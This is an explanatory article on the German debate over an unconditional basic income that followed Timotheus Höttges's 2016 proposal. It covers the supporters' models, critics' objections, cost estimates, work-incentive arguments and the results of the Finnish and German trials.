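# How Germany responded to Timotheus Höttges's call for a basic income, 2016–2018

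## What Höttges proposed and the debate he entered

Timotheus Höttges became chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest telecommunications company, at the start of 2014, after five years as its finance chief, according to the University of Cologne, where he studied. From December 2015 he said in interviews and speeches that Germany might need an unconditional basic income (*bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*, or BGE) as digital technology changed the way people work. Economists, unions and politicians already knew the idea but had seldom heard it from the head of a large listed company whose biggest shareholder was the German state.

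### What the term means

A basic income is a regular payment from the state to every individual. The Netzwerk Grundeinkommen, an association of German supporters, considers a scheme unconditional only if it meets four criteria. The payment must be high enough to live on and take part in ordinary social life. Every person must have an individual legal right to it, whoever they live with. The state must not check income or savings first, and it must not require work or any other service in return.

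Most Germans would have compared this with Hartz IV, the means-tested benefit for jobseekers from 2005 to the end of 2022. Hartz IV met almost none of the conditions on the network's list. Job centres assessed whole households, counted savings and a partner's wages, and cut payments to people who neglected their job search. In 2016 a single adult received €404 a month plus rent and heating. A first refusal of a job could reduce the €404 by 30 percent, and someone who kept refusing could lose the whole benefit.

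Social insurance, by contrast, is funded mainly by contributions from workers and their employers, which together come to roughly 40 percent of gross wages. It covers pensions, health, long-term care and unemployment. Companies pay no contributions on their profits. People who lose their jobs first draw unemployment insurance, usually for up to a year. Under the old rules, they then moved to Hartz IV, so someone with thirty years of contributions could end up disclosing their savings to a job centre, just like someone who had never worked.

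Supporters of a basic income propose two main ways of paying it out. Under a social dividend, everyone receives the full sum each month and higher earners give it back through tax. Under a negative income tax, the tax office subtracts the tax a person owes from the basic income and pays only the difference. If the basic income is B, earnings are Y and a flat tax takes a share t of them, a person gains B − tY either way. With a basic income of €1,000 a month and a tax rate of 50 percent, someone earning €1,000 owes €500 in tax. The social dividend gives them €1,000 and takes €500 back, the negative income tax pays them €500, and in both cases they have €1,500 to spend. The break-even point is B/t, here €2,000. Anyone earning more pays more in tax than the basic income is worth.

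The choice of method therefore changes the gross cost a great deal but the net cost hardly at all. A social dividend looks enormous in a state budget because the budget includes money that goes to well-paid people and comes straight back in taxes. One practical advantage of the dividend is that the money arrives before anyone has to calculate anything, whereas a negative income tax helps a person who lost a job last week only if the tax office already knows about it.

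### An older German argument

Germans had argued about a guaranteed income since the 1980s, when groups of unemployed people, some early Greens and some social scientists took it up in response to mass unemployment. Interest faded after reunification but returned with the Hartz IV reform. Supporters founded the Netzwerk Grundeinkommen in 2004, a few months before the reform took effect. Götz Werner, the founder of the drugstore chain dm, began campaigning soon afterwards, and in 2006 Dieter Althaus, the Christian Democratic premier of Thuringia, proposed his own version.

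Much of that revival grew out of dislike of the job centre and its conditions. Höttges first based his case on technology, and added the older complaint about how the welfare state treats people later in 2016.

### From *Die Zeit* to the Swiss vote

His first widely reported statement came at the end of December 2015 in the weekly *Die Zeit*. According to the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international association of supporters and researchers, he said that people would need basic security in the digital revolution, that a basic income could provide it, and that the state could pay for it by taxing the profits of big internet firms. He meant this as a long-term measure for a society that had been through the technological change, and ruled it out for the present and near future.

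BIEN also lists a second *Die Zeit* interview, in January 2016, in which he repeated the point, but the two may be the same interview. BIEN dates his conversation with the paper's editor, Giovanni di Lorenzo, to 30 December in one report, and dates a conversation with the same headline to 14 January in a later one.

Deutsche Telekom's *We're constantly being manipulated*, an English version of an interview with the business daily *Handelsblatt*, apparently from 2016, partly explains why Höttges wanted to tax internet firms in particular. He put the combined stock-market value of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon at about €1.6 trillion, against roughly €1 trillion for all thirty companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index. He doubted that an independent business model could still emerge in such a market, since the giants bought up whatever looked promising. He also complained on Telekom's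 behalf that Facebook had received European permission to take over WhatsApp in less than a month, while a takeover of a European mobile carrier took a year and a half to clear. A tax on internet firms would have suited Telekom, though that does not make it a bad tax. Höttges soon described the tax base more broadly.

Höttges raised the idea in a talk at the Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charitable foundation. The foundation's *The Networked World* (2016) reports that he told about 70 guests that "Digitization is good!", that many occupations were disappearing while new ones appeared, and that the work of the future would be more fulfilling. He then suggested new systems of social security and named an unconditional basic income, funded by taxing profits, as one possibility. His version of the automation argument was optimistic. He expected upheaval but did not predict that work would run out,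 a much stronger claim that many of his critics responded to.

Telekom also covered the subject on its own website. In January 2016, in Deutsche Telekom's *Primal fear of all things digital*, Höttges announced a year of public discussion with experts from science, politics and business. The site carried an interview with Guy Standing, whom it introduced as a founder and co-president of BIEN. For Deutsche Telekom's *Digitization*, Höttges interviewed Rob Nail, the head of Singularity University, a Californian training and technology organisation, and asked whether machines would replace office workers as well as manual ones. Nail replied that technologists in the 1960s had feared the same of computers, and that whole new occupations had followed. He was worried about the speed of change, because societies had had about fifty years to adapt to computers, but the next changes would arrive within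 a single generation. People would therefore have to keep retraining throughout their lives, he said. Neither man mentioned a basic income, but the need for retraining became a central step in the case Höttges made at the end of the year.

By then the idea had already received much publicity. At the World Economic Forum's January 2016 meeting in Davos, which was devoted to the "fourth industrial revolution", the Nobel laureate Christopher Pissarides supported a universal minimum income, provided that it left people at the bottom of the labour market a reason to work. On 5 June 2016, 76.9 percent of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment to introduce a basic income. Campaigners had suggested 2,500 francs a month for adults, but the amendment left the amount and the financing to a later law.

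The Swiss campaign had also reached German readers. BIEN noted that *Der Spiegel* had published two long articles on basic income within about two months. In the second, the campaigner Daniel Häni and his co-author Philip Kovce argued, much as Höttges later would, that most people with a guaranteed income would keep working, at things they had chosen.

### The *Handelsblatt* interview

Höttges gave his fullest argument to *Handelsblatt* on 20 December 2016. According to BIEN's summary, he said that jobs were turning into projects and permanent full-time employment was becoming less of a norm. Digitisation was raising the demand for specialised skills and threatening existing jobs, including some at Telekom. People should therefore expect periods of unemployment, retraining or part-time work. The welfare state would have to support them through those periods, and he asked why it should not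 replace its complicated system of support with an unconditional basic income.

Höttges put that last step as a question, and it is the step that most needs further argument. Gaps between jobs are a reason to support people who are in one, but longer unemployment insurance or a decent retraining allowance would do that without sending a monthly payment to everyone who has a steady job. Höttges offered several other reasons for paying everyone.

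One of his reasons was dignity. He disliked that he would have to ask for help "even if I've worked throughout my whole life", as quoted in translation in Futurism's *CEO Argues Universal Basic Income Is Necessary for Social Stability* (2017). The complaint fits Hartz IV closely, because a long-serving employee whose unemployment insurance had run out did have to apply and prove need. It supports removing the means test. Extending unemployment insurance would only partly address it, because the longer benefit would also run out. He added that a basic income might encourage people to start businesses.

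Höttges also argued that a basic income would encourage respect for people who do traditionally unpaid work, such as looking after ailing parents. BIEN connected this with his earlier remark in the interview that revenue no longer measures productivity well when people create and share so much for free, as they do on Wikipedia. If he is right, the labour market already fails to pay for a lot of useful activity, and a payment not tied to a job looks less like a reward for idleness.

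The interviewer worried that a basic income would lead to idleness. Höttges conceded that some people would take the money and contribute nothing, but he rejected the picture of a "society of loafers" (*Gesellschaft von Faulenzern*), arguing that people find meaning and identity in what they do. His example, in the *Handelsblatt* interview on Telekom's site, was young Silicon Valley founders who had sold a company and never needed to earn money again, but went on to their next project anyway. This is weak evidence, because such founders are rich enough to choose work that absorbs them. A warehouse worker who receives €1,000 a month from the state faces a different decision, which depends on how tiring the job is and how much of the wage is left after the tax that finances the scheme.

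Höttges acknowledged that a basic income would not pay for itself. "There's no such thing as a free lunch!" he said in Futurism's translation, adding that Germany could not introduce one and leave taxes and social security as they were. He said taxes on profits had to be the basis of a just system, and called this a matter of justice, fairness and solidarity. He feared that the alternative was an era of "radicalization, fanaticism, and terrorism". But he also said he did not really know whether a basic income would turn out to be the right idea, so his support was much weaker than Futurism's headline suggested.

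### What he left open

Neither BIEN's account of the interview nor Futurism's gives an amount for the basic income, a tax rate or a list of the benefits that would be abolished. The amount alone can change the yearly cost by hundreds of billions of euros. In December 2015 Florian Diekmann had calculated that cost for *Der Spiegel* at three payment levels. BIEN reported his figures alongside Germany's total social spending of about €850 billion a year.

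| Monthly payment | Model | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| €664 | Finnish pilot, as then planned | €530 billion |
| about €1,000 | usual figure among German supporters | about €800 billion |
| €1,500 | Swiss initiative | €1.2 trillion |

Dividing the cost by the payment gives about 67 million full payments in each row. Germany had some 82 million inhabitants, so the sums seem to assume that children would receive less or nothing. They also look like gross costs. The net cost would be far smaller, because people would pay part of the money back in tax and the state would stop paying the benefits that the basic income replaced. Even so, the first funding idea could have covered little of the cost by itself. At €1,000 a month, the entire stock-market value that Höttges gave for the four American giants would have covered two years of payments, and a tax on profits would raise only a small fraction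 of that value each year. Höttges later insisted on a wider tax reform, which was more realistic, but he gave no figures for it.

Which benefits a basic income would replace matters as much. Diekmann distinguished a "humanistic" basic income, high enough to give people a free choice about work, from a "neoliberal" one that would abolish much of the existing social security system and its bureaucracy. Höttges's remarks about dignity and care suggest the humanistic kind. His wish to replace a complicated system of support could fit either, depending on whether he meant only Hartz IV and a few smaller benefits or pensions and health insurance as well. When employers praised the idea, union critics were quick to suspect the neoliberal kind.

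### Ten years on

A basic income was still linked to automation in German politics in October 2026, when the Christian Democratic digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, continued to consider it as a response to upheaval caused by AI, according to *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* (2026).

Höttges, still running Telekom, had given an interview to the news agency dpa the month before. In Express' *Sorgt für Frust im Alltag* (2026), he called AI the greatest gift humanity had received in his lifetime and expected it to reduce some routine work while other jobs appeared. He said Germany would need the technology in any case because its workforce was shrinking as more people retired. Much as in 2015, he wanted the gains to reach the whole population, not just a few technology companies. The interview does not mention a basic income, but it was a single conversation, a good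 part of it about roadworks and optimism, so the omission does not show that he had given up the idea.

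## Business leaders and economists who supported a basic income

Other German executives also spoke up for a basic income. BIEN reported that the *Handelsblatt* interview of December 2016 touched on Götz Werner, the founder of dm, with whom Höttges had discussed the idea, and Joe Kaeser, the chief executive of Siemens. Bernd Leukert, a board member of the software company SAP, had backed the idea earlier that year. Thomas Straubhaar, an economics professor in Hamburg, was the leading academic supporter. The four agreed on little besides the term "basic income", and one of them did not want the payment to be unconditional.

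| | Main reason | Monthly amount | Funding | What it would replace | Unconditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukert | a society split by pay | none reported | none given | not stated | not stated |
| Kaeser | people who cannot keep up | none reported | none reported | not stated | no |
| Werner | freedom to refuse work | about €1,000 | tax on consumption | part of existing pay | yes |
| Straubhaar | ageing, digitisation | €1,000, as an example | flat tax on all income | benefits and social insurance | yes, after a waiting period for immigrants |

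### Leukert and Kaeser

Leukert gave his interview to the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* on 21 January 2016, about three weeks after Höttges first spoke to *Die Zeit*. According to BIEN's summary, he feared that digitisation would divide society into a wealthy, well-paid minority and a majority whose salaries were under threat. He believed a basic income would give everyone a fair income and hold the two groups together. Like Höttges, he saw it as a long-term solution.

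Leukert worried about pay, whereas Höttges talked mostly about gaps between jobs. Leukert's concern is a somewhat better reason for paying everyone, since a retraining allowance doesn't help people who stay in work on falling wages. But he did not discuss funding, and without a tax plan nobody can work out whether the majority he saw as threatened would receive more than it paid in.

Kaeser spoke in November 2016 at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*'s economic summit in Berlin. *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen*, a working paper from the metalworkers' union IG Metall (Smolenski, Mohr and Bothfeld, 2018), gives the fullest version of his remarks. He said that some people would be left behind because they could no longer keep up with the speed of the world, and that Germany and Europe could not wait for them without losing out. Society therefore had to make sure they were provided for, he said, and "a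 kind of basic income" would be completely unavoidable.

On 20 November the newspaper reported that the Siemens chief was calling for a basic income. According to BIEN, many readers thought he meant an unconditional one. Two days later the Siemens press office tweeted that he was not demanding an unconditional basic income. He thought the state should ease hardship for people whose jobs suffered from technological progress, but that it could attach conditions to the help.

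The correction was slow to spread. On 23 November, when Siemens works councils from across Germany met in Berlin with Kaeser among the invited guests, IG Metall reported on its website for Siemens staff that he considered an unconditional basic income unavoidable. The item is still in the union's *Archiv der Meldungen* (2016). The *Süddeutsche* followed its report with a week-long series on basic income, including an article on Werner's ideas. More than a year later, Smolenski and colleagues still quoted Kaeser's remark as typical of the argument that digitisation makes a basic income necessary. They also mentioned the heavy job cuts he had announced in January 2018 despite high profits, but not the correction.

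Even without the tweet, the remark was weak evidence that Kaeser supported a basic income, because he described help for people who had lost out, which a means-tested benefit also provides. After the federal election of September 2017, he instead asked the next government, in *Kommentar Joe Kaeser zu den Ergebnissen der Bundestagswahl* (2017), to invest more in digital technology, schools, apprenticeships and above all further training.

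Campaigners nevertheless benefited from the misunderstanding. Ronald Heinrich of Bündnis Grundeinkommen, a single-issue party founded in 2016, told BIEN that Kaeser's remarks were a "tipping point" in German media coverage. He was probably right that they drew more attention to basic income.

### Werner's tax on consumption

Werner had a worked-out model long before digitisation got other executives interested in the subject. He explained it to more than 1,800 people in Hamburg one September evening, apparently in 2006, at an event where Straubhaar also spoke. A local anthroposophical newsletter printed both talks in Hinweis' *„Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen“ (I und II)*.

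Werner came to the basic income through tax reform. He adopted a 1919 proposal by Rudolf Steiner, the founder of anthroposophy, that the state should tax what people spend instead of what they earn. Taxes and contributions on wages make human labour more expensive, he argued, so managers replace people with machines, which are not subject to these charges. A consumption tax applies to the finished product, whether people or machines made it. However, it has no tax-free allowance, so someone who buys only necessities pays the same rate as everyone else. Werner's circle therefore wanted to estimate the tax contained in basic needs and refund it to each citizen, and the basic income grew out of this refund.

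In Hamburg he put the basic income at €950 to €1,000 a month, which he called a "cultural minimum" because it had to allow for some personal development as well as survival. Infants would get a reduced sum, which would rise until they were 18. The payment would peak between the ages of 30 and 45 and then slowly fall.

Werner's main argument in 2006 was that a basic income would give employees the freedom to turn down work. He said Germany had plenty of work but neglected much of it, in families, care, education and the arts. He argued that it lacked a real labour market, because both sides in a market can walk away and most employees cannot. In the new edition of his book, *Einkommen für alle* (Werner, 2018), he made fun of talk shows in which one side says how many jobs technology will destroy and the other how many it will create. His argument holds whichever side is right, because even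 if robots replaced nobody, a person with no savings would still have to take whatever job was on offer.

Werner said a basic income would give everyone more security and freedom, but he acknowledged that most employees would not be richer, because it would in time replace part of their existing pay. If an employee took home €2,500 a month and the basic income were €1,000, her employer could pay €1,500 and the state the rest. If she lost or left her job, she would still receive the €1,000, and no office could make her sell her house first. Unemployment insurance could continue alongside the basic income to protect a higher standard of living.

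He denied that anyone would deduct the payment from wages on a fixed date. He said employers and employees would negotiate, unions would keep the right to strike, and people who could afford to say no would bargain as equals. Smolenski and colleagues quote a blunter statement from his foundation's website, that pay "can be lowered by the amount of the basic income". Unions saw this as a wage subsidy for all.

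Whenever people asked Werner how the state could finance €1,000 or €1,500 for each of 82 million inhabitants, he answered that the basic income would replace part of their wages. If employers pay €1,000 less, their costs fall and they can cut pre-tax prices, which leaves room for a higher consumption tax. But if employees use their new freedom to bargain to keep their old pay, costs stay the same, the higher tax raises prices, and the basic income buys less. Werner did not resolve the problem that the scheme becomes harder to fund as workers bargain more successfully.

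In an interview with Möckli (2006) for the *Basler Zeitung*, Werner wanted to raise value added tax to 50 percent and abolish every other tax. In Hamburg he conceded that the rate would have to be 100 percent if nothing else changed, because the state accounted for half of the economy. At 100 percent, an item that costs €1 before tax sells for €2, so half the price is tax. He expected a better tax system to create enough prosperity for 40 to 50 percent to suffice. At 50 percent, tax is only a third of the price, so the economy would have to grow by 50 percent to produce the same revenue, and the state could spend no more than before.

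Straubhaar told Werner that Germans would shop in Switzerland to avoid the higher value added tax. Werner replied that Swiss customers already crowded into dm's branches near the border, although the tax was 7 percent in Switzerland and 16 percent in Germany. Shoppers clearly care about more than the tax rate, but their behaviour with a gap of nine points is a poor guide to what they would do with a gap of forty. Werner also wanted to phase the change in over 10 to 20 years, one percentage point at a time, but twenty such steps would raise the rate from 16 percent to only 36.

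### Straubhaar's tax reform

Straubhaar agreed with Werner that the welfare state could not continue as it was, but he wanted to cap the consumption tax at 25 percent and raise the rest of the money by taxing income. Booms (2010), in *Ideal und Konzept des Grundeinkommens*, still listed him as a supporter of this mix. In *Radikal gerecht* (2017), Straubhaar instead proposed funding the whole scheme through income tax.

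The book appeared at the height of the debate about robots, and Straubhaar was optimistic about them. He expected people to spend less of their lives working, though not to run out of work, and machines to take over dangerous, dirty and dull jobs. His concern was how to pay for the welfare state. An ageing population needs more support, but contributions come only from wages, so the funding base shrinks each time a robot takes over an employee's work. He proposed taxing all income at one rate when a person receives it, whether as wages, rent, interest or dividends, so that the owners of robots would pay like everyone else.

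However, owners would pay this tax only on profits that a company distributed to them. Alphabet, Amazon and Facebook, three of the four internet giants whose size had troubled Höttges, paid no dividends in 2017, so the tax would have missed most of the profits he first wanted to use for a basic income.

Straubhaar worked through three cases in his part of *Das bedingungslose Grundeinkommen*, a debate volume with Cremer from the Roman Herzog Institut. He assumed a basic income of €12,000 a year and a flat tax of 50 percent.

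| Per year | Cleaner | Branch manager | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross income | €24,000 | €60,000 | €120,000 |
| Tax at 50 percent | €12,000 | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| Basic income | €12,000 | €12,000 | €12,000 |
| Left to spend | €24,000 | €42,000 | €72,000 |
| Net tax rate | 0 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent |

The net rate is t − B/Y, the tax rate minus the basic income as a share of earnings. It approaches 50 percent as earnings rise, so a flat tax is progressive once the basic income is included. These figures make the scheme look slightly better than it is. The cleaner keeps her full €24,000, but she would no longer build up a state pension or unemployment insurance, and would have to buy any extra cover herself.

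Straubhaar called the proposal a negative income tax, after Milton Friedman, but it was a social dividend because everyone would get the full sum each month. He valued its simplicity, since most people would never have to fill in a tax return.

Straubhaar also expected a basic income to give people more reason to take a job. Under the existing rules, someone who moved from benefits into work could lose 80 to 90 cents of each additional euro, because their benefits fell and they began paying contributions. Under a flat tax of 50 percent, the same person would keep 50 cents of every euro earned. Straubhaar acknowledged that a higher basic income needs a higher tax rate, which weakens the incentive to work for everybody who pays it.

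Under Straubhaar's plan, the savings would come from abolishing state pensions, unemployment insurance, Hartz IV, housing benefit and child benefit. The contributions that fund social insurance would end too. For health care he left three options open: compulsory basic insurance with a correspondingly higher basic income, vouchers, or a public health service. He argued that the statutory minimum wage could also go, because everyone's livelihood would be secure without it. He told unions that a basic income would give workers more power than they had ever had, since nobody would have to accept a degrading job.

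### An objection from inside the movement

Many campaigners did not want Straubhaar as an ally. Ronald Blaschke, a basic income supporter from the left-wing party Die Linke, published a long reply, *Radikal gerecht?* (2017), on the website of the Netzwerk Grundeinkommen. He began by noting that as late as 2012 Straubhaar had called the Hartz reforms a blessing for Germany and praised the pressure they put on people to look for work quickly. Straubhaar had also opposed the Swiss initiative of 2016, partly because he considered the sum too high and the funding unclear.

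Blaschke was more interested in Straubhaar's other reason for opposing a basic income in Switzerland. Straubhaar had told the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that the country had no minimum wage and no protection against dismissal, so he saw no need to campaign for a basic income there. To Blaschke, this showed that the German plan was meant to make a deregulated labour market acceptable. This reading is hostile, but Straubhaar's own words support it fairly well. Blaschke added that employees can already resign whenever they like, so weaker protection against dismissal would mainly help employers.

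Another objection was that €1,000 a month could be less than a single person already received from Hartz IV in Frankfurt or Munich, where housing costs could add €600 to €700 to the 2017 standard rate of €409. The objection is weaker nationally, because the average was €767. But Straubhaar had said in an interview that health insurance would still come out of the basic income, and Blaschke put its cost at about €250 a month. That would leave €750, slightly less than the average Hartz IV recipient already had. To leave people with €1,000 after health insurance, the state would have to pay each of them about €1,250.

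Blaschke did agree that employees ultimately earn the employer's share of social contributions too, and he considered the freedom to say no a great advantage of any sufficient basic income. He thought a high payment alongside a strong welfare state would strengthen workers in wage negotiations. But a low payment that came with cuts to other protection would strengthen the owners of capital, because people would still need their jobs and have less to fall back on without them.

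## Economists and executives who rejected the idea

Thomas Sattelberger, a former board member of Deutsche Telekom, told Germany's top managers in February 2017 to stop holding forth about a basic income. In *Arbeit statt Opium* ("Work instead of opium"), a column for the business monthly *manager magazin*, Sattelberger (2017) wrote that he was alarmed to see company leaders "von Siemens über Telekom bis SAP" among the supporters. He named the companies but none of the executives. He also counted Siemens as a supporter more than two months after its press office had corrected that impression.

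Sattelberger complained that these leaders had not said what a basic income would cost, who would pay for it, or what kind of society would support people and expect nothing in return. The complaint about cost was fair in Höttges's case, because he had given no amount and no tax rate.

Sattelberger's main argument was demographic. He expected Germany, unlike the United States, to lose more jobs over the next ten years to a shrinking workforce than to robots. That left a decade to move people out of routine work and into technology, health, education and management. He said the problem was underqualified people rather than overintelligent machines, and he wanted schools, universities and employers to train people. He also wanted the state to separate health and care insurance from employment, and to merge basic benefits, housing benefit, child supplements and tax allowances into simpler support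 based on need.

Like Sattelberger, Höttges expected a great deal of retraining and disliked the complicated benefit system, but the two disagreed about whether support should depend on need. Sattelberger did not say who would pay a 50-year-old clerk's rent during a year of training, and gaps like this had led Höttges to call for a basic income.

### Fuest and the employers' organisations

Sattelberger cited Clemens Fuest, president of the Munich economic research institute Ifo, as saying that the idea of people working mainly to be creative and fulfil themselves was debated largely among an elite. The remark fits Höttges's example of rich Silicon Valley founders rather well. Sattelberger added that this elite was upper-middle-class with a touch of anthroposophy, which was probably a dig at Werner.

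He gave no source for the remark. Fuest had spoken to *Zeit Online* about basic income in December 2016, but krautlandnews' *German anti-UBI economist* (2016), an anonymous blog post, quotes a passage in which he made a different argument. He said Germany already had a basic income, because the state supported anyone who had used up their own means. He argued that an unconditional one would be unaffordable and that people would stop working in large numbers. The blogger objected that Hartz IV was not a basic income, since job centres could cut it to nothing. The blogger is right about the term, but this does not affect Fuest's prediction about work.

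Employers' organisations made similar arguments, mostly a little later. In March 2020 the BDA, the confederation of German employers' associations, rejected a basic income as unaffordable and said it would discourage effort. The BDA's *Bedingungsloses Grundeinkommen* (2020) names no executive, but it answers the argument that digitisation makes a basic income necessary. The BDA argued that some tasks would disappear and good new jobs would appear, for which people needed modern training and flexible working hours. Like Sattelberger, the BDA wanted to separate health and care insurance from employment, which would also have lowered its members' wage costs.

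Guido Raddatz of the Stiftung Marktwirtschaft, a pro-market think tank, named Höttges and Kaeser in *Das bedingungslose Grundeinkommen – ein Luftschloss* (2019) and described the support of such executives as brief and abstract. He suspected that some of them feared blame for the social effects of their businesses and wanted to pass the responsibility to the state. He offered no evidence of that motive, and Höttges had at least proposed that companies should pay through taxes on profits.

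The employer-funded Institut der deutschen Wirtschaft objected on grounds of fairness. Its magazine, iwd (2019), cited a survey in which eight in ten Germans thought it fair that people who achieve a lot should earn a lot. Almost as many wanted the unemployed to receive clearly less than people in work. These answers don't show that Germans reject a basic income, because people who also earned a wage would still have more than those who did not.

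### What it would cost

Gerhard Bäcker, a social policy researcher at the Institut Arbeit und Qualifikation, compared the cost of a basic income with Germany's public finances in 2016. He was not responding to Höttges in particular. Paying €1,000 a month to 82.5 million people would cost €990 billion a year. Smolenski and colleagues set out his figures in their paper for IG Metall.

| 2016 | € billion |
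|---|---|
| Basic income of €1,000 a month | 990 |
| Possible savings on other benefits | 90 to 176 |
| Left to finance | 814 to 900 |
| All tax revenue | 705 |
| All social spending | 918 |
| National income | about 2,300 |

The state would save €176 billion if it abolished Hartz IV, social assistance, child benefit, youth welfare and similar programmes completely, but only about €90 billion if it kept the services they include, such as help for children and the unemployed. Either way, the new taxes would have to raise more than all existing taxes did. Total tax revenue would rise from about 23 percent of gross domestic product to roughly half, with social insurance contributions on top.

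Bäcker's calculation leaves social insurance in place. Straubhaar wanted to abolish it, which would cut another €554 billion of spending but also end the contributions that paid for it. Much of that spending was on health care, which people would still need.

The services union ver.di put the cost of a basic income at €900 billion or more. Its 2017 paper *Risiken und Nebenwirkungen einer wohlklingenden Idee*, which is aimed at the basic income movement in general, estimates that value added tax would have to rise to around 150 percent to cover that cost. Werner had conceded a rate of only 100 percent.

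The union did not show in its two-page summary how it reached the 150 percent rate, but a rough check makes the figure understandable. At that rate, tax makes up 60 percent of the price, so shoppers would have to spend €1.5 trillion to produce €900 billion in tax. That is only a little less than German households' total spending in 2016. But households would also receive the extra €900 billion. If they spent all of it, total spending would reach €2.4 trillion, and a tax rate of 60 percent instead of 150 would raise the money while letting them buy as much as before. (Both calculations ignore the existing value added tax.) The union's estimate therefore looks too high if people spend what they receive, though a 60 percent rate would still encourage a lot of tax evasion.

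Supporters usually replied that only the net cost matters. In his debate with Cremer, Straubhaar described his plan as essentially a tax reform, so it makes little sense to count the payments without the taxes that recover them. ver.di accepted part of this when it wrote that, for most people, the state would put money into one pocket and take it out of the other.

In *Der löchrige Traum vom Schlaraffenland* ("The leaky dream of the land of plenty"), Hilmar Schneider (2017), of the labour research institute IZA in Bonn, accused the Swiss campaign of using a conjuring trick to cover nearly two-thirds of the cost, by relabelling 128 billion francs of existing earnings as basic income. He was right that most Swiss would have gained no extra money, but for the same reason their payments would not have been much of an extra burden.

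Even if one accepts the net-cost reply, tax rates would have to be much higher. Raising the remaining €814 to €900 billion through a flat tax on national income would take 35 to 39 percent of every euro, on top of existing taxes and contributions. At 39 percent, a single person earning €5,000 a month would pay €1,950 and receive €1,000. A couple with two children and the same total income would pay the same tax but receive €4,000, if children got the full amount. Many families would gain overall, but everyone would keep less of any additional earnings.

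In 2007, the German Council of Economic Experts made an official estimate of the net shortfall under a cheaper plan, which Dieter Althaus had proposed in 2006. Althaus wanted to give adults on low earnings €600 a month plus €200 for health insurance, as a negative income tax. The council calculated that this would leave a gap of €246 billion a year in the short term and €227 billion in the long term. According to the BDA, the council found that closing the gap would take a payroll tax of 21 percent and an income tax rate of 61 percent.

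Schneider acknowledged that part of that gap arose because Althaus also wanted to cut taxes sharply. He added that, in IZA's own calculations, nearly half of the total effect came from changes in people's behaviour. In the council's figures, by contrast, the gap shrank once the council allowed for long-term effects. The plan was far short of money in both sets of calculations, but they don't settle how much people's reactions would add to the cost.

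### Whether people would still work

Schneider used an example to explain why he expected people to work less. In it, a worker earns €15 an hour, pays 30 percent in taxes and contributions, and prefers to work 40 hours a week. That comes to about €2,600 a month before deductions and €1,820 after them. Schneider then added a basic income of €1,000, first without a way to fund it and then with a tax to pay for it. He set the tax so that a full-time worker would pay €1,000 more and end up with the same €1,820 as before.

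| Per month | No work | 40 hours a week | Kept from each hour's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings only | €0 | €1,820 | €10.50 |
| Basic income with outside money | €1,000 | €2,820 | €10.50 |
| Basic income paid for by tax | €1,000 | €1,820 | €4.73 |

If the money for the basic income comes from outside, an hour's work still pays €10.50, but the person needs the money less and, in Schneider's example, cuts back to 24 hours. If the scheme is funded by tax, a full-time job brings in only €820 more than not working. Schneider concluded that the person would then choose to work very little and live on slightly more than the basic income. His tax is realistic for a payment of this size, because the extra €1,000 in tax is about 38 percent of gross pay, within the range that follows from Bäcker's figures.

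The fall from €10.50 to €4.73 is arithmetic, but the 24 hours and the near-zero hours depend on how much Schneider assumed the person values free time compared with money. A standard textbook formula shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a person's satisfaction equals a × ln(income) + (1 − a) × ln(free time), with the weight a chosen so that 40 hours a week is the best choice before the reform. The tax-funded scheme then reduces the best choice to about 9 hours if the person regards all 112 waking hours in a week as available for work, or to about 24 if care, housework and travel leave only 60 hours to choose from. Neither result is close to zero, but both would leave the scheme short of money, because Schneider's tax covers the €1,000 only if people keep working 40 hours.

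His example also omits Hartz IV, which a single person without work or savings could claim. Smolenski and colleagues put the average entitlement in 2018 at €730 a month, including housing costs. Taking full-time work at €1,820 raised that person's income by €1,090, compared with €820 under the tax-funded basic income. The basic income would still reduce the gain from working, but by far less than the table suggests. Someone on Hartz IV who wanted a part-time job might even gain, since the benefit rules could take more of each extra euro than the roughly 68 cents that Schneider's combined deductions take. The loss is more serious for people whose savings or partner's wages had kept them from claiming Hartz IV, because they would get €1,000 without having to look for work.

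Schneider expected further drawbacks. Employers would have to pay more for unpleasant jobs and would raise their prices, more people would work off the books, and fewer would invest in education. It is odd to count the higher wages as a drawback, because supporters such as Werner wanted workers to be able to demand them, and a cleaner's extra pay could easily outweigh the higher prices.

### What the trials found

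Supporters hoped that experiments would settle the question. In 2019, Jürgen Schupp, a sociologist at the Free University of Berlin, argued in iwd for testing several models and then weighing their costs and benefits. He later helped run the German trial.

Finland tried one version in 2017 and 2018, paying €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people aged 25 to 58. They did not have to look for work and kept the money if they found a job. In the first year the researchers found no significant effect on employment. According to the final *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment*, employment among recipients then rose by six days more than in the control group over one year. Finland had tightened its rules for unemployment benefits at the start of 2018, so this small gain is hard to interpret, as Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health acknowledged in *Results of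 the basic income experiment* (2020). Recipients also reported less mental strain.

The trial increased the financial reward for working, which a tax-funded basic income would not do for most employees. For an unemployed Finn who found a job at €2,000 a month, it reduced the share of pay lost to taxes and withdrawn benefits from 66 to 43 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence that unemployed people do not give up on work as soon as the state stops checking on them, but it offers little evidence of how full-time employees would respond to higher taxes.

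The German Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen was closer to the case in Schneider's example. From June 2021, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years. About 140,000 private donors funded the payments, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*. The Brussels Times reported that the study concentrated on people aged 21 to 40 who earned between €1,100 and €2,600 a month. Most participants therefore had a wage they could have given up.

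Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues compared 107 people who received a basic income with 1,580 who did not, and found no effect on whether recipients were employed. Recipients did not cut their weekly hours either. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, in *Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen* (2025), also found that recipients had better mental health and saved about a third of the money.

Schneider had objected to such trials in advance because outsiders pay for them, so participants face no higher tax, and because nobody gives up a secure job for a payment that will soon end. His first objection applies to both trials. The German one, with only 107 recipients, could also have been too small to detect a modest change in working hours.

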